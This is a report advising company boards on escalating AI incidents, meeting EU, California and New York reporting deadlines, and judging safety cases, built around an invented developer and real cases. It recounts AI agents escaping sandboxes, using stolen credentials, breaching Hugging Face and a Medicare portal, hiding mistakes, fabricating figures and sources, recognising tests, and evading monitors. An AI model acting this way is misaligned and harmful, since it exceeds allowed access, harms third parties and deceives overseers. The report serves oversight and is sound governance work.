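The chief risk officer makes the call and keeps it to about ten minutes, because engineers will object that a director cannot repair a server and that briefing one wastes time in an emergency. The chair asks whether the model has stopped, who outside the company may be at risk, whether anyone has warned them, and what staff still do not know. If executives want to restart the work, she can insist on hearing their reasons first. In the second Boeing case, the court refused to treat good reporting as evidence of disloyalty, which should ease any worry among company lawyers that a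 director who knows about a problem can later be blamed for it.

### The legal deadlines

The developer also has to tell governments about some incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets four reporting deadlines for companies that sign it. California and New York set their own.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | When the clock starts |
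|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 9.3 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code, Measure 9.3 | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code, Measure 9.3 | A person's death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code, Measure 9.3 | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |
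| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Company discovers the incident |
| California SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | The same |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Safety incident covered by the act | 72 hours | Company determines that an incident occurred |

The bill New York's legislature first passed also started the reporting period when a company learned enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, so lawyers should check the final wording on this point too.

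The EU deadlines apply when a company reasonably suspects that its model was involved, even indirectly, so it cannot wait for proof that the model caused the harm. The first report must give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. Staff note what they do not yet know and can add the root cause analysis later, in updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Executives who want to delay may need to hear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the Code.

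Some alarming events fall outside these rules. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm. They are injury or death from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, injury or death from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which needs no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

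As far as is known, the Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the fourth kind could plausibly apply. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, always on a small scale. The state could call that deception, but the company could answer that the agents were trying to fool the program that scored their test, and that this alone does not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

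European law is similarly unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal research model that did most of the work in the breach. The commercially available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, though with its usual safeguards reduced, and its involvement might be enough to trigger the rules. Because lawyers can spend days on such questions, the invented developer informs its chair of an event based on what the model did, before anyone has decided whether the law requires telling a regulator.

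### Working back from five days

The Code specifies business days in other measures but not here, so the five-day limit presumably means 120 hours, weekends included. The invented developer plans to file at hour 96, leaving a day for mishaps. Its lawyers need a day to check the report, so staff must finish a draft by hour 72. Reconstructing what the model did takes about two days, so it must begin by hour 24. That leaves only the first day to detect and triage the incident and notify executives and directors.

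| Hours after the first alert | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The monitoring system alerts the person on duty |
| 1 | The person on duty stops the model unless the alert has a confirmed harmless cause |
| 4 | The response team assigns a level and copies the logs |
| 8 | The chief risk officer, chief executive and head of legal know |
| 12 | The committee chair knows |
| 24 | The committee has a one-page note; lawyers have listed every deadline; reconstruction begins |
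| 72 | Staff finish the draft report |
| 96 | The company files |
| 120 | Legal limit |

Counting from the first alert is stricter than the Code, which counts from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. It also avoids an argument over whether an engineer's suspicion counts as the company's knowledge.

For a disrupted power grid, the limit is 48 hours, so staff would file a shorter report at about hour 40 and mark what they did not know. New York's 72-hour limit would also call for an early version. If someone's life is in imminent danger, California's 24-hour rule applies, and the company should contact the authorities as soon as it understands the danger. None of these reports needs the chair's approval, because requiring it could make the company miss a deadline if the chair did not answer the phone.

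Responders copy the logs before making repairs because fixing the problem can destroy evidence. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes a rule that the provider of a high-risk AI system must tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later finding on what went wrong. The rule does not govern general-purpose models as such, which are a separate category, but following it is a good habit for their developers. OpenAI preserved the storage of a compromised service when it took the service offline on July 5, which presumably helped investigators later.

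### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's research agents installed software through Artifactory, a service that stores packages so that the agents do not need the open internet. In May some agents began leaving each other notes there. In the first note, an agent asked whether another agent could upload a missing file. By May 26 agents had found a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet, and had created pages on Hugging Face using login tokens that its users had left exposed.

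The table shows what OpenAI's staff learned and did, according to the company's technical report, and how the invented developer's rules would have classified each event.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned or did | Level under the invented rules |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Next meeting |
| June 27 | Responders linked a network scan to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route into other systems; the test continued | Immediate: same weakness within 90 days |
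| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory; they took it offline | Immediate |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resumed on a rebuilt service | Chair hears the reasons for the restart |
| July 17 | Having read of Hugging Face's breach, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data | None |
| July 19 | A new alert led responders to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | Immediate |
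| July 20 | Responders connected their agents to the breach and told Hugging Face | Update to the chair; EU clock running if the Code applies |

The first agent reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13, and Wijk and colleagues count about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board as taking part. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, in The Record, reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced its part on July 21. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had led the attack.

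Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The invented rules, which also benefit from hindsight, would have sent the June 27 finding to the chair two weeks before the attack, but only if the responders had known what another team saw in May. OpenAI writes that on July 5 and 6 the message board's existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Information that had not reached those leaders was unlikely to reach a director under any reporting rules.

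So the company needs one incident log that every team writes to and searches. Each entry should include the test environment's name, as the model register does, because agents from different experiments were using the same service. The log also has to cover security and safety. According to Financial Express, OpenAI at first viewed the July events mainly as a security issue. A security team that finds a flaw in a package service will fix it, as OpenAI's did within two days, but it may not ask why the agents were looking for a flaw.

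The best opportunity for a director was probably the restart on July 7. A chair who had heard on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service could have asked whether anyone had tried to break the rebuilt version before the agents could use it again. Even a good answer from staff might have been wrong, since the agents later found previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI has not said publicly when it told its directors. Its technical report says teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response, and it names the Safety and Security Committee as the independent oversight body. But the report's table of key events, which gives times to the minute, has no entry for notifying the committee or any director. Wijk and colleagues could not have established the date, because OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their scope. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers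 to a response plan for grading incidents and notifying "appropriate internal teams", but it sets no time limit for telling directors.

After the attack, OpenAI said it would write severity-based triggers for signs of misalignment, including attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also promised to make clear who decides whether to pause or resume work, isolate a system or notify outsiders. Those decisions went wrong between May and July. A board reviewing the new plan should check that it names the directors as well as the teams, and that it sets a deadline in hours.

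### The Medicare portal

A second OpenAI case concerns access on June 18 to a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after it happened.

The exact day in August is not known, so the company may have taken anywhere from 10 to 40 days to tell the government once it knew. Even 10 days is longer than the five the EU Code allows for reporting a serious cyber breach. That limit is only a comparison, because the Code governs reports to European authorities and this access may not have been serious enough to count. It is also unclear when OpenAI's directors heard, and whether they heard before the government did.

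Under the invented rules, the chair would have heard within 12 hours of the first alert in August. The committee could then have asked each day why the agency responsible for the portal still did not know. The owner of a system may need to change passwords or check records at once and can do so without the full story, but executives often want to finish investigating before they tell an outsider, to avoid giving a wrong account.

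### What OpenAI now discloses

In September 2026, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had been almost dormant for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define when and how it shares such incidents.

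OpenAI then published the rules on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Until then, the company had often waited to collect several cases before reporting them, or had reported them in the documentation for a new model. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any employee can now flag a case for investigation and ask for it to be made public. Each published report is to cover what happened, any harm, how the company found out, how far it investigated, what it thinks the case means, what it still does not know and what it is doing in response. OpenAI may publish a report before it has fixed the behaviour.

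The table lists the six cases, with discovery dates from Financial Express. Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives July 18 and May 15 as dates when incidents happened, The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* gives October 2025 and April, and OpenAI's technical report gives May 12.

| What the models did | Happened | Discovered | Level under the invented rules |
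|---|---|---|---|
| Put stray instructions into 27 summaries of their own work, including one to ignore the developer's messages | July 18 | August 9 | Next meeting |
| Told their own later steps to hide mistakes from the user | During training of GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | Next meeting |
| Used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures they could not find | May 15 | May 25 | Immediate |
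| Uploaded a file to the internet so that they could cite it as a source | Apparently October 2025 | May 25 | Summary |
| Passed messages between separate training runs through Artifactory | From May 12 | May 25 | Next meeting |
| Shared a spreadsheet through a public website although the task allowed only local files | April | April 16 | Summary |

The access-key case would have gone to the chair, although the harm seems to have been slight. In May, different agents used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face, and in July the attack began with 14 more credentials. A rule based on damage would not have escalated the first two events. Using someone else's credentials is an early step in many attacks, and staff can recognise it without estimating what might follow.

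The two uploads belong in the summary only if the files contained nothing confidential. If they contained customer data or model weights, both uploads should be reported to the board immediately. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring now gives incidents like the spreadsheet case its highest priority, P0. Such an incident can still have a lower level for the board, because P0 governs how quickly staff respond, and a quick response may keep the matter small.

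Some behaviours are too common to report case by case, so the committee should receive them as one finding with a rate and a few examples. During GPT-5.6 Sol's training, OpenAI's monitors found that 2.15% of the summaries they checked, or 215 in every 10,000, contained instructions from the model to itself to hide mistakes. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 0.27%. Astra may well conceal less, but it is also better at evading monitors, so some of the drop could be concealment that the monitors missed.

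The scheme's weak point is the choice of cases. The Indian Express reports that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a flagged case needs further investigation. They are the right people to judge the technical question, but they also have a stake in how safe the models appear. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. In the meantime, a board could ask each quarter for a list of the cases that an employee wanted published but the company withheld, with the reason for each, since at most companies the list would be short enough to read in full.

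### How long incidents go unnoticed

Almost all the legal deadlines run from when the company learns of an event, so a developer with poor monitoring can meet those deadlines and still report an event months after it happened. Nine days passed between the first theft of Hugging Face's credentials and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible. The gap was at least 44 days in the Medicare case and apparently more than 200 days for the file uploaded as a source. The invented developer's committee therefore gets two figures for each incident, the time from event to discovery and the time from discovery to report, and a note of whether staff or an outsider noticed it first.

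Recent months nearly always look better in these figures than they were, because some incidents are discovered late. Suppose model C misbehaves ten times in November, and staff notice six of the incidents within a day and the other four after three months. A December report shows six incidents for November and an average delay of less than a day. A March report shows ten incidents for November and an average delay of more than a month. The committee should see updated figures for older quarters, including late discoveries, before it concludes that monitoring has improved.

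OpenAI has some evidence of improvement. Business Today reports that the company now monitors all training runs that use reinforcement learning on its frontier models, all evaluations of them, and staff use of its coding agent. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through the new system, the security team was alerted about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a real case in September, a model reached the internet and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

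The company ran the replay itself, on an incident it already understood. The result also depends on which escape the time is measured from. By OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, so the replay probably starts from a later escape, on the night of July 9. Live agents might also learn to avoid a monitor, which recorded agents cannot do. The September case is better evidence because its agents were live, but it is only one case.

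Staff also have to act on an alert. On June 27, responders correctly traced the alert to the test and found the message board, but they let the test keep running. OpenAI is building a system that ends an evaluation if the person it pages does not respond quickly. That would help when nobody reads an alert, but it would not have helped that day because responders had read it. The invented developer therefore requires staff to stop a test whenever an agent gets past a network control. Directors can check whether staff follow this rule by asking how many such alerts there were in the quarter and how many of those tests kept running.

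### Warning signs from people and institutions

Employees often know about a weakness long before it causes an incident, but those who work with it every day may stop seeing it as worth reporting. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* reports that an anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that "models have broken out of sandboxes before" and that the company always tries to patch them. Four people familiar with the company's training told Reuters that evaluations run so fast and produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up. A director who had heard either comment in the spring would have had reason to ask about containment.

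SB 53 creates a legal route for such knowledge to reach the board. A large frontier developer must let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report dangers or violations anonymously. It must give each employee who reports a concern monthly updates, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

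The invented developer goes further. It opens the channel to all staff and contractors, because the engineer who maintains a package service may not count as someone who works on safety risk. It also does not hold urgent reports until the end of the quarter. If an employee reports that model C has been using a colleague's password, the 12-hour rule applies, as it does to any other immediate finding. A report that accuses the chief risk officer or the chief executive goes straight to the chair.

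Directors should read the reports in the employees' own words, with identifying details removed. Suppose an employee writes that nobody has opened model C's alerts since March, and the executives' digest records "a concern about monitoring coverage". The digest is accurate, but a director would learn only from the original that the company needs to act this week. Under the EU Code, companies should also make it easier for users, customers and other outsiders to report serious incidents, and should check the press, social media and research papers for them. Outsiders were the first to disclose both the Hugging Face attack and the wiki posts, so someone with access to the incident log should read what outsiders send in.

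Resignations are harder to interpret. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His exit led other former employees of AI companies to explain their own departures. Directors can learn little about a particular model from a warning about the whole industry. It is more useful to find out whether the person had raised a specific concern inside the company, with whom, and what came of it. At the invented developer, a committee member offers an interview to everyone who leaves a safety role, and the head of legal confirms in writing that no exit agreement prevents them from answering.

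Numbers help directors tell a pattern of departures from ordinary turnover. Suppose the invented developer has 40 safety staff and 15% of them leave in a typical year, or 1.5 a quarter. If people decide independently, the chance that five or more leave in one quarter is about 2%, so five departures go to the next committee meeting with an explanation. They may all have joined one start-up, which would not be evidence about safety at the company but would still leave it short of testers. A single departure also goes to the committee if nobody else can run the biology tests.

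A single overdue test already has its own trigger. When tests of three different models run late in the same quarter, a shortage of people or computing power is a more likely cause than three unrelated problems, and the committee should hear about the shortage. Unfilled safety posts and repeated requests for exemptions from a test also suggest a shortage.

A formal demand from a regulator goes to the chair within a day, and routine correspondence goes into the quarterly summary. The head of legal checks every question from a regulator or journalist against the incident log. If a question describes an event missing from the log, the developer treats it as an immediate finding, because someone outside the company may know more about the model than the company does.

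Brown recommends exercises to test whether escalation triggers and committee decisions work. A good exercise for the invented developer would use the facts of June 27. The staff on call would receive a simulated alert about a network scan on an ordinary evening, without warning, and learn only what OpenAI's responders had learned by then. The chief risk officer would record whether they stop the test, whether they find the earlier sighting in the log, and how many hours they take to call the chair.

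## Assembling the evidence directors need

The committee chair can learn in a ten-minute call at night that staff have stopped model C. Deciding whether C should run again, with access to more of the company's systems, is harder, and the committee needs a written paper to do it. The executives who write that paper will usually want a particular decision.

### Starting from the decision

A committee can accept a risk, limit it or refuse it. OpenAI limited one in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold because it first wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs and tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It refused one in September, when it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, cites the Wall Street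 Journal's report that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train further from the same base model, so someone will later have to judge whether the new version is good enough.

To accept a risk, a director needs to know the *residual risk*, meaning how bad the harm could be and how likely it remains with safeguards in place. To limit the risk, she needs to know how much each restriction would help and what burden it would add. OpenAI's expanded monitoring, for instance, adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers. To refuse, she needs to know what the company would lose and what new evidence would justify asking again. Whatever she decides, she needs to know how far to trust the figures and who disputes them.

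The invented developer's board papers therefore have eight parts.

| Part | What it contains | What a director should send back |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that events could prove wrong | "The model is safe" |
| Evidence for and against | The strongest results on each side, with dates and model versions | A list of passes |
| Uncertainty | A range for each main figure, and the assumption that matters most | A single number |
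| Safeguards | The failure rate of each, and how and when staff tested it | "Monitoring is in place" |
| Residual risk | The remaining harm and its likelihood, next to the risk tolerance | A colour or the word "low" |
| Dissent | Objections in the staff's own words, and a list of the people consulted | "No concerns raised", with no list |
| Conditions that void the conclusion | Events that would reopen the decision | "Subject to change" |
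| Options | At least one stricter than the executives recommend, with costs | Approve or reject |

The head of research drafts the claim and the evidence for it. The chief risk officer writes up the evidence against it and collects dissenting views, because an author who wants approval rarely makes the opposing case well. The paper is six pages long, with the test records attached.

### The EU's model report as a template

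The fullest official template is the model report that companies following the Code of Practice prepare for the EU AI Office before putting a model on the market. Its core, set out in Measure 7.2, is a detailed justification for regarding the model's systemic risks as acceptable. The company must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed, including how any outside evaluators influenced the decision.

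The justification has to include safety margins. Under Measure 4.1, these allow for a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, for tests that failed to draw out its full ability, and for safeguards that people get around or switch off. Model A shows how a margin works. Its safeguards had to defeat at least 80% of criminal groups to keep the yearly risk of a major attack within 1%. If they defeat 90%, then with the same estimates as before (a 20% chance of a serious attempt and a 25% chance that it succeeds with A's unrestricted help), the risk is:

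0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.5%

The risk would still be within the tolerance if only one of the estimates were too low by a factor of two, but if both were, it would be 2%, which exceeds the tolerance. Directors should be told this explicitly.

The same arithmetic shows what would void the conclusion. With the other figures unchanged, it fails if the chance of a serious attempt rises above 40% a year, if A's help gives a group more than a 50% chance of success, or if the safeguards defeat fewer than 80% of groups. Staff can watch for each of these changes, which they could not do if the company wrote only that its conclusion depends on "the threat environment".

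Under Measure 7.3, the company provides all test results relevant to understanding the risks, explains how it ran and scored each test, and compares the scores with human performance where it can. It describes how hard testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and what access and resources they had. It also compares the risks the model poses when safeguards are in place to those it poses when its abilities are fully drawn out, and states the safeguards' limitations.

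For every relevant test, the Code also requires at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show a reader what the test was like and whether the scoring seems sensible, but they are unlikely to include rare failures. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, five random samples have only about a 10% chance of including an example. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150 samples. The company must therefore also provide any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even if it was not in the sample. The invented developer has internal audit draw the samples, because a test team might replace a dull or embarrassing transcript with a better one.

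The report includes any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, subject to confidentiality. If no outside evaluator helped test the model, the company has to show that it met the Code's conditions for doing without one. The company also describes its plans for developing the model over the next six months and any change that affects how risks should be managed, such as the model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

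Under Measure 7.6, the company updates the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially weakened. These grounds include a listed condition coming true, new tools or further training, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one, and news that a test was misleading. The company must complete the update before it releases a changed model. It must also produce a fresh report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will be on the market within a month. The invented developer applies the six-month limit to every risk its committee accepts, so each approval lapses after six months unless someone renews it.

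The template has two gaps for directors. Measures 7.1 to 7.6 do not require the company to report disagreements among staff, although the Code elsewhere lists room to challenge decisions as a sign of a healthy risk culture. They also do not require it to report the options it rejected. A regulator may not need those, but a director who sees only the chosen course can do little except approve it. The duty to report also starts only when a model is placed on the market, so model C may never have a model report, although the board still has to judge its risks.

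### A safety case for model C

A *safety case* makes the reasoning behind such a conclusion explicit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note their history in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and says they can also inform decisions about internal use.

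Suppose the invented developer's executives want model C to work in three more internal systems for three months: the research code, the staff chat system and the scheduler that starts training runs. OpenAI acknowledges that risk rises when its employees give a model this kind of access. One danger is that C tampers with model E's training. The safety case has a main claim, three supporting claims, the evidence for each, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

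- Main claim: C will not change E's training without someone noticing and reversing it within a day.
  - Claim 1: C rarely or never attempts sabotage.
    - Evidence: staff found no attempt in the 40,000 tasks C did last quarter.
    - Argument: a model inclined to sabotage would probably have tried it at least once in that much work.
  - Claim 2: If C attempted sabotage, someone would notice.
    - Evidence: testers told C to hide flaws in code 200 times. Automated monitors caught 176 attempts, and human reviewers caught 15 of the other 24.
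    - Argument: C would be no better at hiding a change of its own than one it was told to hide.
  - Claim 3: Staff could reverse the change in time.
    - Evidence: in a drill, they stopped C in four minutes and restored E's code in three hours.
    - Argument: a real change would be no harder to undo than the one in the drill.

The tree's main weakness is that all three claims depend on the monitors and reviewers, so the claims provide closer to one layer of protection than three. The monitors and reviewers are the evidence for Claim 2. Claim 1 depends on them because "no attempt found" means little if C can hide its attempts. Claim 3 depends on them because staff can reverse only what they have noticed.

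Staff can also work out how much the clean record proves. When nobody has seen an event, the data are still consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an average of up to about three such events in the same period. Here monitors and reviewers together catch 95.5% of attempts and miss 4.5%, so the number of unnoticed attempts that staff cannot rule out is:

3 ÷ 0.955 × 4 quarters × 0.045 ≈ 0.57 a year

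That is about one every 21 months. The true number may well be zero, so this is not a forecast. But if the committee tolerates at most 0.1 a year, a quarter without incident is not enough evidence that C meets that limit.

A real assessment, by Apollo Research at OpenAI, has a similar structure. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims being assessed: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Model C's tree lacks the claim about training and would be stronger with it. The evidence for that claim comes mostly from training data and records of what training rewarded, so it would depend less on the monitors.

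A full safety case is too long for a board committee to read. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, expects that a finished one could easily run to hundreds of pages. Directors can manage with the tree of claims that makes up the argument, the evidence for its weakest branch, and a one-page critique by someone assigned to attack it. Without that critique, the neat structure may reassure the people who wrote the case more than it tests their reasoning.

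### What OpenAI and Anthropic now write down

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that such cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

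The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers would clean their training data, penalise models that exploit a test environment, and use versions of the model in training to attack their own sandboxes. They would also store transcripts where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release.

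Several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists as reviewers the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The executives responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Individual vetoes are a strong rule, but all the listed reviewers are executives, so a board would need its own right to see the safety case, any veto and how the executives resolved it.

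OpenAI has put some of this into practice. It wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases and that models must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. According to The Insider's Russian report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, any research task in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. The system that enforces this can stop a task's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and for frontier research it blocks all requests if it fails. A board paper needs this kind of detail because a director can ask staff to demonstrate it. thezvi doubts whether the proposal would be enough but thinks that, fully implemented, it would be far ahead of current practice.

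Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July 8), Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Each report covers all public models together, along with any internal models whose risks of misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. For each kind of catastrophe, staff set out how it could happen, the evidence on each model's abilities and behaviour, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. They then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

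Anthropic must also use these reports to account for its past conduct. It must describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from its previous account, explain decisions to use a model internally between reports, and admit where it missed its own safety goals. A board could usefully ask executives for a similar account, because directors learn more about executives' promises from last quarter's results than from this quarter's plans.

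Before approval, Anthropic asks staff to criticize the draft report, looking for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide, and promptly send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors therefore see the criticism in writing, which few frameworks provide for, but only after the decision. Under the 2025 policy, they were due to receive the reports before the company went ahead.

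The exception is that both the board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to risks that other developers already create. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, presumably judges whether the exception applies, and is also one of the two executives whose approval would otherwise be enough. A board with such a rule should ask to see every comparison with competitors, including those the executives consider minor.

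A company can set a fixed risk tolerance and refuse any model that exceeds it, however useful, or it can weigh risk against benefit and accept more risk for a more useful model. Under either approach, the board paper should state the residual risk before the benefits, so that directors can see how much risk they are being asked to accept in return for the benefits.

### Why test results can mislead

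All these documents depend on tests, and a model can pass a test for reasons that have little to do with safety.

A model may score low on a test of dangerous tasks because the testers didn't try hard enough. Suppose a model completes 10% of the tasks with one hour of computing per task, 16% with ten hours and 22% with a hundred. The score is still rising, so the 22% depends on the testers' computing budget as much as on the model's abilities. Directors should ask for results at several levels of effort, a list of the tools and expert help the testers had, and a comparison with a version of the model trained not to refuse. They can trust the score more if the last large increase in effort barely changed it.

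A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and OpenAI's September guidelines propose that developers track test recognition and set levels of it that would block further work. Suppose testers give model C 500 chances to exceed its permissions and it does so in 10, or 2%. In 300 of the transcripts it writes that it might be in a test, and all 10 violations come from the other 200. The 5% rate in those 200 is probably the better guide to how C behaves in real use. Even that may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing so. The supporting evidence to request is this breakdown and results from tasks copied as closely as possible from real use.

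Monitors may no longer be able to rely on a model's written reasoning, as with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the model's evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

Less readable reasoning also makes a fall in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The underlying rate could be unchanged only if the share of misbehaviour that gets flagged had also halved. When executives report fewer flags, a board should ask for that share for each model. It should also ask for evidence of what the model did rather than what it wrote, such as access logs, and for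 evidence from tools that inspect the model's internal activity. Finally, it should ask whether automated graders saw the model's reasoning during training. Under OpenAI's guidelines, they should not, because a model whose reasoning is graded may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless.

OpenAI has since suggested making this a condition of progress. In a proposal reported on December 1, 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each set level of capability, and that the first test should centre on whether people can monitor the model. They would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step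 reasoning. A director who receives one should therefore ask what the model can do when it has time to reason.

The damage from time pressure is easy to miss, because a shortened test still produces a score. Even the EU Code lets a company submit its full model report up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and the company provides an interim version in the meantime. The interim version must give the reasons for proceeding, but it doesn't have to include the detailed test documentation. A board can set executives a stricter rule by requiring the test results before it decides. It should also see the planned and actual length of each test, the reason any test was shortened, and every change that staff made to the model after testing it.

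Finally, developers often use their own models to grade tests because there are too many transcripts for people to read. A grader built by the same company may share the blind spots of the model it is grading. Anthropic's policy describes a more serious version of this problem that could arise once AI can do most AI research. AI might then also produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and investigators would have to consider whether AI systems had manipulated the evidence.

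Staff can check a grader with little work by rereading a random sample of the transcripts it passed. Suppose a grader reads 1,000 transcripts, flags 20 and passes 980. Rereading only the 20 flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms but not missed problems. If staff reread 300 random passes and find no mistakes, the grader's error rate among the passes is probably below 1%, which still leaves room for about ten missed problems. Directors should ask for this check of the passes, and for a comparison with another developer's model as grader.

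### Two summaries of the same request

The executives' request for model C might reach the committee like this:

> Model C passed its safety evaluations, monitoring is in place and residual risk is low. Management recommends approval.

Every word could be defended, but a director has nothing to test or dispute. The same request, on the same invented evidence, could look like this:

> Executives ask to give model C write access to the research code, staff chat and training scheduler for three months. They claim that if C changes model E's training, someone will notice and reverse it within a day. Staff found no sabotage in 40,000 tasks last quarter. When testers told C to hide flaws in code, monitors and reviewers missed 9 of 200 (4.5%; 95% range 2% to 8%). We cannot rule out about 0.6 unnoticed sabotage attempts a year, and our tolerance is 0.1. In other tests, C exceeded its permissions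 in 5% of the runs where it showed no sign of recognising a test. The chief risk officer consulted five engineers, two of whom would refuse scheduler access because "we might not find a bad run until months later". We recommend chat access, read-only access to the scheduler and E's code, and write access to other research code. C could then affect E's training only by persuading a person or finding a security flaw. We have not tested how well it persuades staff. Full access would save about 30 staff hours a week, and refusal would delay E's tests by two weeks. Our conclusion no longer holds if C gets a new tool, if monitors catch fewer than 85% of attempts, or if C gets past any access control.

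The longer version takes about two minutes to read. It changes the likely decision because the figures do not support full access and the executives no longer ask for it. A director can see what remains untested and make approval conditional on testing it.

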